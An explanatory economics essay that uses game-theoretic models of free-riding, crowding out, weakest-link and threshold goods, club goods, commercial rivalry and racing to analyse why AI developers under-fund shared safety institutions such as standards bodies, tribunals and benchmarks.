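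The order in which developers commit also matters. In the example, the largest developer could announce that it will contribute nothing before the others decide what to give. If they believed it, the two middle developers would fund $10 million between them. The largest would lose about $13.9 million in benefits but save $20 million, for a net gain of about $6.1 million. The group's surplus loss would return to $40.5 million. Varian proves that contributions made in sequence never add up to more than simultaneous ones, and can add up to less. His remedy is to have those who gain least relative to their costs move first. If the four smaller developers committed to paying nothing, the largest would still do best by paying its $20 million. It would also pay when moving first if it valued the institution more than about 2.7 times as much as the next developer did, because the smaller institution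 that the others would fund would then be too poor a substitute.

### Why outside money may add nothing

Suppose five identical developers with logarithmic benefits give a standards body $10 million, and a foundation adds $6 million because the body could usefully spend $50 million. The developers still want to stop at a total of $10 million, where another dollar is worth a dollar to each of them. They therefore cut their combined contributions to $4 million, so the grant saves them $6 million and the body's budget stays at $10 million. If they share the cost equally, each now pays $800,000 instead of $2 million.

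Economists call this crowding out. In this model, developers cut their contributions by one dollar for every dollar granted, until they give nothing. A grant of $15 million would raise the budget by only $5 million, and a foundation that wanted a $50 million budget would have to pay for all of it.

The result is related to a theorem about redistribution. In the examples so far, a developer's wealth has no effect on what it gives, so moving money between developers changes nothing. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that provision can stay the same even when richer contributors do want to give more. Each contributor divides its income wᵢ between its contribution gᵢ and everything else it buys. The amount it spends on everything else depends on the total provision, and can be written kᵢ(G). Adding up all the contributors' budgets gives:

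w₁ + … + wₙ = k₁(G) + … + kₙ(G) + G

Only total income appears on the left, so G cannot depend on how that income is divided. If a government takes $2 million from one contributing developer and gives it to another, the first cuts its contribution by $2 million and the second raises its own by the same amount. Both still spend the same amount as before on everything else.

The theorem holds for a single public good, when everyone affected by a transfer was already contributing and nobody loses more than it had been giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised it and showed that larger transfers change who contributes, and therefore how much the group provides. Transfers from free-riders to contributors can raise the total. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a survey of this research, describe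 a case with one contributor and two free-riders. If each free-rider gives the contributor a dollar, the contributor is two dollars richer and may give more. All three gain if the extra provision is worth more than a dollar to each free-rider. This works only if the contributor gives more when it is richer. A developer that already has all the cash it needs might keep the money.

The same logic applies to public funding. Faias and colleagues explain that when a government taxes contributors a fixed sum and spends it on the public good, private contributions fall dollar for dollar. A $6 million levy on the five developers would therefore replace $6 million of their voluntary contributions, as long as no developer was taxed more than it had been giving. A $50 million levy would work because it would exceed their voluntary contributions. Once they had withdrawn those, the rest of the levy would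 raise the institution's funding to the joint optimum.

Economists have long doubted that crowding out is complete. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the theory also implies that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows, which does not resemble actual charity. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Economics of Charitable Giving*, studies have found that crowding out is partial at most. Laboratory evidence fits the theory better. When the experiment in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* unexpectedly redistributed income within groups, total contributions did not change, as Warr predicted, although individuals adjusted by less than the theory requires.

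A likely reason crowding out is only partial is that donors care about giving itself as well as what the gift achieves. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) added to the model the "warm glow" people get from their own contributions, along with motives such as guilt and social pressure. A company may get a similar benefit from being seen to pay, through a better reputation with customers, regulators and potential recruits.

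A small addition to the example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each developer also receives a reputational benefit of ln gᵢ, in millions of dollars, from its own contribution. It now gives until:

10/G + 1/gᵢ = 1

Without a grant, each developer gives $3 million and the institution has $15 million. With a $6 million grant, each gives about $2.3 million and the institution has about $17.6 million. The developers give $3.4 million less in total, so the grant adds $2.6 million instead of nothing. Under this assumption, a developer never stops giving completely, because the reputation it would gain from its first dollar is always worth more than the dollar. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* finds that in a large economy, crowding out is complete if everyone would stop giving at some level of provision, but there is none if a substantial fraction of people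 would never stop.

Private information and urgency can also weaken crowding out or even reverse it. The $6 million grant adds nothing only if the developers know about it and know what one another will do. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, a grant can displace less than its own value, exactly its own value or more. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that Britain's war effort did not slacken between 1941 and 1944, even as American mobilisation increasingly strengthened its side. They argued that in such urgent periods a country may spend the whole benefit of its allies' help on more defence. Developers might behave the same way for a while after a serious AI accident.

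Crowding out is probably more severe among a few large companies that know one another's budgets than among a charity's thousands of donors. Each developer can see how much money the institution has, and employs staff whose job is to avoid unnecessary spending. A funder that gives money without conditions can expect developers to offset a good part of it by cutting their own contributions.

### Counting the public's benefit

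The joint optimum includes only the developers' benefits. Suppose the benefit to everyone else is 20 times one developer's benefit, so that B(G) = 200 ln G. The combined marginal benefit is then 250/G, which equals 1 at the social optimum of $250 million. Nash provision of $10 million is 4% of that.

An agreement that ended free-riding among the developers would raise funding from $10 million to $50 million. That is still only a fifth of the social optimum, but it would cut the social surplus loss by 64%, from about $565 million to about $202 million. Eliminating the rest of the loss would take another $200 million in funding.

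The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and the result again depends heavily on curvature. With the same factor and the first quadratic curve in the table, the social optimum would be $14.8 million, barely above the developers' own optimum of $14 million. With the square-root curve, it would be $6.25 billion. A case for large public spending on a shared institution therefore needs evidence both that the public has a large stake and about what the institution would do with the extra money.

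A single government acting for the whole public would be by far the largest beneficiary, like Big Atlantis. It would fund the institution up to $200 million on its own, which is 80% of the social optimum. The remaining loss would be only about $6 million, though taxpayers would pay the whole cost of an institution that also serves the five developers. But the public that benefits from a safer model lives in many countries. If 20 governments each valued the institution as much as one developer does, each would want to stop contributing once total funding reached $10 million, and the 25 players together would provide no more than the five developers did alone.

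## How the type of institution changes the problem

So far we have assumed that every dollar counts equally, whoever gives it, and that developers benefit from the total. This assumption suits a shared research fund, where $1 million from a small developer buys as much research as $1 million from a large one. Contributions combine differently in other institutions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the ordinary sum with two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only what the smallest contribution provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution matters, as when any one person's success wins a prize for the whole community.

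A security protocol roughly follows the weakest-link rule. If five developers exchange confidential test results, a thief only has to break into the least careful of them. An openly released test suite roughly follows the best-shot rule, provided everyone adopts the best suite available and ignores the others. A tribunal has a threshold, because it cannot open below a certain budget.

The table shows what five identical developers would do under each rule. The first three rows use the logarithmic benefit curve from the previous section, with *a* = 10.

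| Institution | Rule | What developers do on their own | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research fund | Sum | $10 million in total | $50 million in total |
| Security protocol | Weakest link | Any equal amount up to $10 million each | $10 million each |
| Open test suite | Best shot | One developer spends $10 million | One developer spends $50 million |
| Tribunal | Threshold | Nothing, or the full $30 million | $30 million |

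### Protocols that fail at the least careful user

Under the security protocol, each developer pays for its own precautions, but all five get only the protection that the lowest spender provides. Anything a developer spends above that level is wasted, so it does best to match the lowest spender among the other four, up to the point where another dollar of security is worth only a dollar to it.

Raising the lowest level by a dollar costs the group n dollars, because every developer has to spend one. The joint optimum therefore requires n × b′(x) = n, where x is what each developer spends. The n cancels, leaving b′(x) = 1, which is also the point where a developer acting alone would stop. Varian shows that when members are identical, the best equilibrium is the optimum, however large the group. A developer cannot free-ride here, because cutting its own spending lowers its own protection.

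But low spending is an equilibrium too. If all five developers spend $2 million, none gains by spending more alone, and the surplus loss is $40.5 million, as large as for the research fund. Raising its spending to $10 million costs a developer another $8 million and brings it $16.1 million in benefits if the other four do the same, but nothing if any of them doesn't. The increase is worthwhile only if the developer believes there is at least about a 50% chance that all four will match it. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be 84% confident in each. With ten developers, it would need to be 93% confident in each of the other nine.

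Committing in sequence removes this risk. In Varian's model, the first developer to move knows that the others will match it, so only the highest equilibrium remains. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) considers players who can commit to a rule for responding to one another, rather than to a fixed amount, and identifies matching the lowest investment as the best rule for weakest-link games.

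The result is less favourable when developers value security differently. Let a be 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5, as in the previous section. The two developers with the lowest values stop at $5 million, and the rest have no reason to go further. To maximise their joint surplus, each should spend $10 million, so the provision ratio is 50% and the surplus loss is $9.7 million. The developers that care least set the level of provision here, whereas the developer that cared most set it in the research fund. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) placed the equilibrium at the same point, the most that the least willing contributor would give. Adding members also raises the chance that one of them is careless, and Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow if members' costs differ.

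The more willing developers could pay the others to catch up. Moving to $10 million would leave each of the two low-value developers about $1.5 million worse off, but the other three would gain $12.7 million between them, more than enough to compensate the two. It is less certain that anyone would offer to pay. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of smallpox eradication, a weakest-link good because one remaining outbreak anywhere would have defeated it. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease. International assistance came to $98 million, and the United States alone stood to save about $150 million a year. Yet governments gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly required, and the campaign nearly failed.

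Few protocols follow the weakest-link rule exactly. Careful developers can limit what a careless one can leak, for example by sharing less with it. Hirshleifer handled such cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. As the larger contributions count for more, the protocol becomes more like the research fund and developers have more room to free-ride.

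### Test suites that one developer can supply

With a best-shot good, one developer pays and the others use the result. If the suite can be larger or smaller, that developer spends only $10 million on it, although $50 million would be best for the five together. The others can't close the gap by building small suites of their own, because nobody would use them. They would have to give the first developer money to build a larger one.

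Hirshleifer concluded that under-provision is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule. In Varian's simpler model, under-provision is equally bad under both rules when developers differ, because one developer then does all the work under the sum rule too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), subjects free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as Hirshleifer had predicted.

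Deciding who builds the suite is a problem in itself. Suppose it costs a fixed $6 million and is worth $10 million to each developer. Any of the five would build it if sure that nobody else would, but each would rather wait. If they cannot communicate and are all equally reluctant, each builds with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between building and waiting. Let q be the chance that a given developer does not build. Building brings a certain $4 million, and waiting brings $10 million if at least one of the other four builds, so:

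4 = 10 × (1 − q⁴)

This gives q = 0.88, so the chance that nobody builds is q⁵, or 53%. There is also an 11% chance that two or more developers build overlapping suites. The chance of no suite is 36% with two developers and 57% with ten. Developers could prevent most of this waste with a short conversation, since each prefers paying for the suite to having none.

A party with a large enough stake will often provide a best-shot good by itself. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine. A private American foundation paid for the research, mainly with American children in mind, and the whole world now uses the results. AI Impacts (2016) applied his classification to a future in which governments lead AI development. It classed the technical problems of making AI safe as best-shot and expected that, without a race, some government would probably make a substantial attempt to solve them.

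### A tribunal that needs the whole sum

Suppose a tribunal costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of five developers, so together they would gain $20 million from it. If nobody else contributes, a developer would have to spend $30 million to get $10 million, so it contributes nothing. If the other four each contribute $6 million, the tribunal opens only if the fifth does too. By withholding its share, the fifth would save $6 million but lose $10 million, so it contributes. It is therefore an equilibrium for all five to contribute, and also for none to.

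Unlike in the linear game, where keeping the money was best whatever the others did, a developer here wants to pay if it expects the others to pay, so the obstacle is coordination. When no single country's benefit covers the cost but the combined benefit does, Barrett expects countries to supply such a good if they can coordinate their contributions, as European states did to build the physics laboratory CERN.

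Coordination still requires trust. If money paid towards a failed tribunal is lost, a developer should pay only if it sees at least a 60% chance that all four others will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be 88% confident in each. An assurance contract would remove the risk of paying for a failed tribunal by collecting the money only if enough developers commit.

The developers also have to agree on shares. Any split that adds up to $30 million and charges nobody more than $10 million is an equilibrium, so each developer has reason to argue for a smaller share. Equal shares may not be acceptable to all of them. If the tribunal were worth $20 million, $10 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million to the five developers, the last two would refuse to pay an equal share of $6 million. Shares of $12 million, $6 million, $6 million, $3 million and $3 million would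 leave all five better off.

Two assumptions make the tribunal look easier to fund than it may be. One is that nobody covers a missing share. If a developer drops out early enough, the other four can pay $7.5 million each and still gain $2.5 million each. A developer that expects this will drop out, because it would gain $10 million without paying, instead of a net $4 million. Only one developer can profit this way, because if two dropped out, the remaining three would have to pay $10 million each and would only break even. Each of the five would therefore like to be the one that drops out. The other four could discourage this by committing in advance not to cover for anyone.

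The other assumption is that the tribunal cannot operate on a budget below the threshold. If $24 million would fund a slower tribunal worth $9 million to each developer, a defaulter would lose $1 million of benefit and save $6 million, and free-riding would return. A threshold deters default only when a defaulter would lose more in benefit than it saves by withholding its share. This is more plausible when a tribunal is being founded than later, when it can survive a cut by hearing fewer cases.

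### Protocols that gain value with adoption

An incident-report format becomes more useful as more developers use it. Suppose there are five developers, and adopting the format costs each one $2.5 million but brings it $1 million for every other developer that has adopted it. A developer that adopts loses $500,000 if two others have adopted and gains $500,000 if three have. It is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to adopt the format, and also for all five to adopt it and gain $1.5 million each.

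A temporary subsidy can move developers from one equilibrium to the other. If each developer considers only how many others have already adopted the format, the first needs $2.5 million, the second $1.5 million and the third $500,000. The fourth and fifth then join without help. The subsidy is a one-time total of $4.5 million. Developers that expected the others to follow would need less. Once all five have adopted, a developer that abandoned the format would lose $4 million in benefits and could not recover its adoption cost.

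Barrett uses driving as an example of pure coordination. Gibraltar moved to the right-hand side of the road in 1929 and Sweden in 1967, both to reduce accidents with traffic from neighbouring countries, and neither needed an agreement to force it to switch. In his classification, which AI Impacts reproduces, pure coordination needs no cost-sharing and little enforcement, although participation has to pass a threshold. Coordination can also keep a poor standard in place. Barrett cites an argument that the QWERTY keyboard persists because everyone already knows it, even though a different layout might serve everyone better.

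However, universal adoption of a protocol doesn't ensure that anyone will maintain it. Revising the protocol is still an ordinary public good, so its users have the same incentive to free-ride as members of the research fund.

### An early model of cooperation in AI

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), an early formal treatment of free-riding on AI norms, also uses a threshold. It models when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines, of which an earlier survey had counted at least 84. The model has 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. Cooperators give up a fixed fraction of their resources. If too few members of a group cooperate, there is some probability that everyone in that group loses a fraction of what they have.

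The researchers in the model imitate each other rather than calculate the best strategy. The model repeatedly picks two at random, and the better the second is doing, the more likely the first is to copy the second's strategy. Occasionally a researcher switches strategy at random. LaCroix and Mohseni varied the group size, the cost, the required share of cooperators, and the perceived probability and severity of failure, and computed how much time the population would spend at each level of cooperation in the long run.

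Cooperation did better when it required little sacrifice, when groups were small and when researchers believed that failure was likely and serious. Perceived probability and severity mattered only through their product, so a 10% risk of losing everything had the same effect as a certain loss of 10%. Cooperation could still fail when it required little sacrifice. In many cases a mixture of cooperators and defectors was stable, but the population still spent most of its time near universal defection.

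Group size matters because it changes how often one person's choice is decisive. Suppose half of all researchers cooperate and a group needs at least half its members to cooperate to succeed. In a group of five, the threshold is three, so a member is decisive if exactly two of the other four cooperate, which happens 37.5% of the time. In a group of 20, a member is decisive only 17.6% of the time. If failure means an expected loss of 50%, cooperating is worthwhile when it takes up to about 19% of one's resources in the small group and about 9% in the large one.

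LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small, decentralised agreements with voluntary membership. They also advise against bundling many demands into one agreement, since a researcher who rejects any part may reject the whole. They present these lessons as tentative hypotheses that need empirical evidence.

The recommendation to form small groups is less useful for frontier developers than it appears. In the model, each group suffers only from its own failure, so a small group that succeeds is safe whatever happens elsewhere. But a serious AI accident would harm developers outside the group responsible, and dividing five developers into two small groups would not change that. The results on cost and perceived risk apply more directly because they do not depend on dividing the group.

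### Which institutions can exclude non-payers

Buchanan developed the theory of club goods in 1965, and Essential Scholars (2023) explains it with a swimming pool. More members lower the cost per person but leave less room to swim. The best number of members depends on the size of the pool, and the best size depends on the number of members, so Buchanan solved for both together.

A tribunal is a good candidate for a club because it can refuse to hear cases from developers that haven't paid. Its hearing time is limited, too. Suppose the $30 million tribunal has s members, who share its cost equally, and each member adds delays that cost every member $300,000. The total burden per member, in millions of dollars, is:

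30/s + 0.3s

This is $7.5 million with five members, $6 million with ten and $7.5 million with 20. Five frontier developers would benefit from admitting five smaller companies and then either stopping expansion or hiring more judges.

Exclusion also removes the temptation to let the other four pay. A developer that drops out of an open tribunal still gets $10 million of benefit if the others cover its share, but it gets nothing if the tribunal excludes it. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) notes that private and group interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable but non-rival, because supply is not limited and providers can make users pay.

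But excluding a developer from a tribunal can also hurt the members. They may want to bring a complaint against the company that refused to join, and they can't if it is outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. If the tribunal charges fees per case, only the parties to a dispute pay, while other developers benefit for free because the tribunal makes promises more credible. High fees may also discourage complaints that would have clarified the rules for everyone.

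A standards body can exclude non-payers more easily, by withholding its certification mark, although it cannot stop them from following a published standard. If the mark is worth more than $10 million a year to each of five developers because customers look for it, the body can charge each developer $10 million a year and raise the $50 million that the standard should ideally receive. This is Olson's idea of using members-only benefits to fund a public one. This approach fails if customers do not care about the mark, or if a developer is so well known that it doesn't need one.

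Exclusion can be wasteful when serving another member costs nothing. If a smaller company values membership at $4 million and the fee is $6 million, it stays out, and that $4 million of benefit is lost. Lower fees for smaller companies would recover some of it.

Lessons from incidents are hard and unwise to restrict. Engineers change employers, and a fix that appears in one company's product gives its rivals a clue to the problem. Even if members could keep a warning secret, an outsider that repeated the mistake could cause an accident that damaged trust in the members too. Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise needed to apply the lessons is easier to hold back, at least for a time. A club could therefore publish its lessons and charge for training and advice.

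### Why frontier benchmarks are under-supplied

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks used to compare AI models. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that valid benchmarks for the most capable models are under-supplied because their makers capture only part of the value. Researchers, regulators and customers all rely on the scores, but the maker pays for the experts, the checking and the regular replacement of questions.

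The argument has the same form as Olson's, but replaces a member's share of the group's benefit with α, the fraction of the benchmark's total value that the maker receives. If the maker is one of five identical developers and gets only its own benefit, α is 0.2. On the logarithmic curve, it then invests $10 million of an optimal $50 million, as in the best-shot case. Counting the public's benefit, as in the previous section, lowers α to 0.04 and raises the optimum to $250 million, but the maker still spends $10 million. Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α and list its real value as an open question.

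Their second argument is that costs rise as models improve. A question distinguishes between leading models only if it is about as hard as they can manage, so easy questions have to be replaced, and only a small number of experts can write good replacements. The evidence covers more than 1,000 professionals and comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that expert judgment is scarce and expensive, but it does not measure how far investment falls short, and micro1 has a commercial interest in the conclusion that such experts are valuable.

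Benchmarks also complicate the usual case for making a non-rival good free to all. One laboratory's use of a question takes nothing directly from another, but a public question can end up in training data, and models may then answer it from memory. Open release can therefore destroy the value of a suite that a developer paid to build. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping live questions secret while publishing how the benchmark works, including who governs it, how it chooses experts and when it retires old questions. Secrecy makes exclusion possible, since the body holding the questions can charge developers for a test.

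More money from developers would not necessarily produce better benchmarks. A developer that pays for a benchmark can choose tasks on which its own models do well and benefit from the resulting publicity. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor their makers' models. Companies that distrust the published scores then run their own evaluations, often repeating each other's work.

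## How commercial rivalry and shared danger change the gap

So far we have assumed that each developer weighs only its own costs and benefits. But developers compete for many of the same customers and the same small pool of researchers. This gives them a reason to contribute less to a shared institution that helps everyone, because a rival may use the money the institution saves it to cut prices or build a better model. Developers also share a danger, since one developer's accident could make the public lose trust in all of them, or worse, and this gives them a reason to contribute more.

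### A developer that minds its rivals' gains

One simple way to add rivalry is to let each developer subtract θ times its rivals' average net gain from its own. At θ = 0 a developer ignores its rivals' fortunes, and at θ = 1 it cares only about its lead over the average rival. Writing ḡ for the rivals' average contribution, developer i maximises:

b(G) − gᵢ − θ × (b(G) − ḡ)

Another dollar from developer i raises b(G) equally for everyone and doesn't change ḡ. The developer therefore stops giving when:

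(1 − θ) × b′(G) = 1

On the logarithmic curve with a = 10, total provision is then $10 million × (1 − θ), so a θ of 0.5 halves it from $10 million to $5 million. The joint optimum stays at $50 million. Counting the developers' dislike of each other's gains in the sum would not change it, because the five objectives add up to (1 − θ) times the developers' combined net gain, which peaks at the same level of provision. The provision ratio falls from 20% to 10%, and the surplus loss rises from $40.5 million to $70.1 million.

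Voluntary funding would reach $50 million only if θ were −4, meaning that each developer valued a dollar gained by any of its four rivals as much as a dollar of its own.

The other benefit curves give different results for the same degree of rivalry:

| Benefit to each of five developers | Provision at θ = 0 ($ million) | Provision at θ = 0.5 ($ million) | Joint optimum ($ million) | Surplus loss at θ = 0 ($ million) | Surplus loss at θ = 0.5 ($ million) |
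|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, a = 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 40.5 | 70.1 |
| Square root, a² = 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 250 | 160 | 202.5 |
| Quadratic, a = 3, c = 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 40.5 |
| Quadratic, a = 1.1, c = 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 160 | 202.5 |

In the last row, the first dollar is worth only $1.10 to each developer, so a θ of just over 0.09 is enough to end voluntary funding. In the row above it, free-riding alone causes only a small loss, but rivalry makes that loss five times as large.

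Rivalry also weakens institutions that looked easier to fund. Without rivalry, five identical developers could reach the optimum for the weakest-link security protocol, at $10 million each, because a developer that cut its spending would lose protection itself. With rivalry, the harm that the cut does to its competitors partly offsets its own loss. The best equilibrium falls to $5 million each, with a surplus loss of $9.7 million.

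The $30 million tribunal needed $6 million from each of five developers and was worth $10 million to each. If one developer withholds its share and the others' money is lost, that developer gives up a net gain of $4 million, while each rival goes from a gain of $4 million to a loss of $6 million. Above a θ of 0.4, it would rather let the tribunal fail. Under an assurance contract, which would refund the others, it would pay at any θ below 1. The contract therefore protects contributors from rivals who would withhold money to hurt them, as well as from bad luck.

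Rivalry also makes the threat to stop paying in later years somewhat less effective. With θ at 0.5, the five developers need a discount factor of at least 0.56 to sustain contributions of $10 million each a year, compared with 0.49 without rivalry. A company with ordinary patience still meets that requirement easily.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and θ probably differs between institutions. A secretariat that circulates incident reports saves a rival few resources that it could use to compete, while pooled computing power frees chips that the rival can use to train its next model.

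### When a strong developer pays too much

If developers benefit unequally, each one contributes until its own marginal benefit, minus θ times its rivals' average marginal benefit, equals 1. If the institution hurts a developer's rivals, their marginal benefit is negative, so subtracting it raises the amount a rivalrous developer wants to contribute.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit by making its competitors more expensive to run. The competitors then produce less, so the firm can raise its price or its market share. This can pay off immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market, whereas cutting prices to drive competitors out loses money at once for an uncertain gain later. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

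In their model a dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow. A rise in the small firms' marginal cost pushes up the price that the dominant firm can charge for its existing output, by:

rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly small firms expand in response to the price rise. The strategy is profitable if this price rise exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's average cost.

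Suppose a dominant developer has 60% of the market, the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, and small developers' elasticity of supply (εₛ) is 2.5. A mandatory testing standard raises the cost of handling a thousand requests by $2 for small developers and by 50 cents for the dominant developer. The price per thousand requests can rise by $1, so the dominant developer earns 50 cents more on each thousand. If customers were three times as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only 50 cents, which would just cover the dominant developer's added cost.

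A fixed annual testing fee works differently because it doesn't raise the cost of serving an additional request. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) points out that a company deciding whether to enter a market looks at its average cost, which includes such fees. A fee that existing developers barely notice can therefore keep out a newcomer.

The logarithmic example can also show over-funding. Suppose a standard brings one strong developer 10 ln G but costs each of its four rivals 2 ln G. The combined benefit is only 2 ln G, so the joint optimum is $2 million. The strong developer spends $10 million even if it bears its rivals no ill will, because part of its benefit comes from taking their customers. With θ at 0.5, it spends $11 million. Provision is then five and a half times the joint optimum, and the developers' combined surplus is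 $5.6 million lower than it would be at that optimum.

If outsiders gain 200 ln G from the standard, as in the earlier example, the socially optimal spending is $202 million, far more than the strong developer spends. So a standard that burdens rivals may still deserve more funding, ideally with its rules rewritten so that small developers can meet them cheaply.

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government action to slow frontier AI have warned that it could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. This charge is hard to prove or dismiss in general. Salop and colleagues acknowledged that there was little decisive evidence that firms seek costly regulation solely to protect their profits, and that the same rule can raise both consumers' welfare and some producers' profits. They suggested checking whether a rule could plausibly raise its supporters' profits. If it couldn't, profit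 doesn't explain their support, but the rule may still be a bad one.

### What a shared danger adds

Shared danger can increase both contributions and the loss from under-provision. Suppose the institution also makes an accident less likely, and that this is worth another 10 ln G to each of five identical developers. Without rivalry, they now provide $20 million instead of $10 million. The joint optimum also doubles, to $100 million, so the provision ratio stays at 20% and the surplus loss doubles to $80.9 million. With rivalry at θ = 0.5, they provide $10 million and the loss is $140.3 million.

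At θ = 1, a developer cares only about its lead. Shared danger would then prompt no contributions, because a loss that falls equally on everyone doesn't change anyone's lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and faster deployment raises the risk of ruin. The harm from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it drops out of the choice between deploying and waiting, and its size deters no one. Greater harm even widens the range of conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. The harm drops out only if a developer faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits. If one developer's caution lowers the risk, or persuades a rival to be cautious too, the size of the harm does affect the choice.

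### From budgets to races

Most formal work on rivalry between AI developers concerns races, and measures lost safety or excess speed, whereas the examples above measure an institution's budget. The incentives are closely related, because one developer's caution protects all developers, but only the cautious one loses time and market position. However, a result about months of delay can't be converted into dollars for a standards body.

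*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes an early model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each competitor starts with some capability x and gives up an amount s of it for safety. The one with the highest x − s wins, and its technology then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A competitor that leads by 0.1 can give up nearly 0.1 more for safety than its closest rival and still win, so close races are more dangerous. The model also includes "enmity", a counterpart to θ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses to describe how far firms would prefer a rival's victory to a disaster.

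In the 2016 model's most surprising result, sufficiently hostile competitors take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, open information is often safer, because competitors that discover they are far apart stop cutting corners. In their draft, the losers' systems can also cause harm. The race becomes more dangerous as the overall risk depends more on the losers, because losers tend to have cut more corners and everyone can free-ride on the safety work of others.

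Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the same problem in 2019 without a formal model. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* summarizes it, all the companies end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions hardly change.

### How fast three rivals would race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the excess speed. Three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each dangerous step, but prolongs exposure to the models that already exist.

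A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

A developer accepts another month of delay if the month lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. With N developers and a monthly discount rate r, the hurdles are:

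Under a common rule: r

In a race: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

A common rule sets one research share for all three developers, so all they lose by delaying is the wait for their money, 0.25% a month. In a race, each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The contest term adds another 7.5 percentage points. It depends on κ, how much a head start improves the odds (0.075 a month), and π, the prize's share of the industry's final value (0.5). The racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

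| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff, without counting losses to everyone else. Even so, the takeoff under this rule is almost four times as long as in the race.

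The contest's share of the gap depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap with the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of its hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

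### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

If one developer alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Most of this reduction comes from the restrained developer itself. It was responsible for a third of the hazard, and removing nearly all of that third would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react. Their reaction accounts for the remaining four percentage points. By Gan's formula, the rivals still finish in about 20 months, while the restrained developer needs 69. The first small cut in its research would produce no response from the rivals, because in this calibration their reasons to speed up and to slow down exactly cancel. If the prize were smaller relative to the value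 of the businesses, the rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up.

Extra safety work also achieves less in a race than it would under a common rule. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racers would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. A common rule with the same share for safety would bring it to 4.1%. If each month of research produced a quarter more safety knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but it falls only to 66% because the racers speed up. Across the higher research yields that Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain. Developers may therefore use part of the benefit of a shared safety fund to move faster. This speeding up also limits what voluntary audits, such as those in the September 2026 White House accord, can do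 about the race itself.

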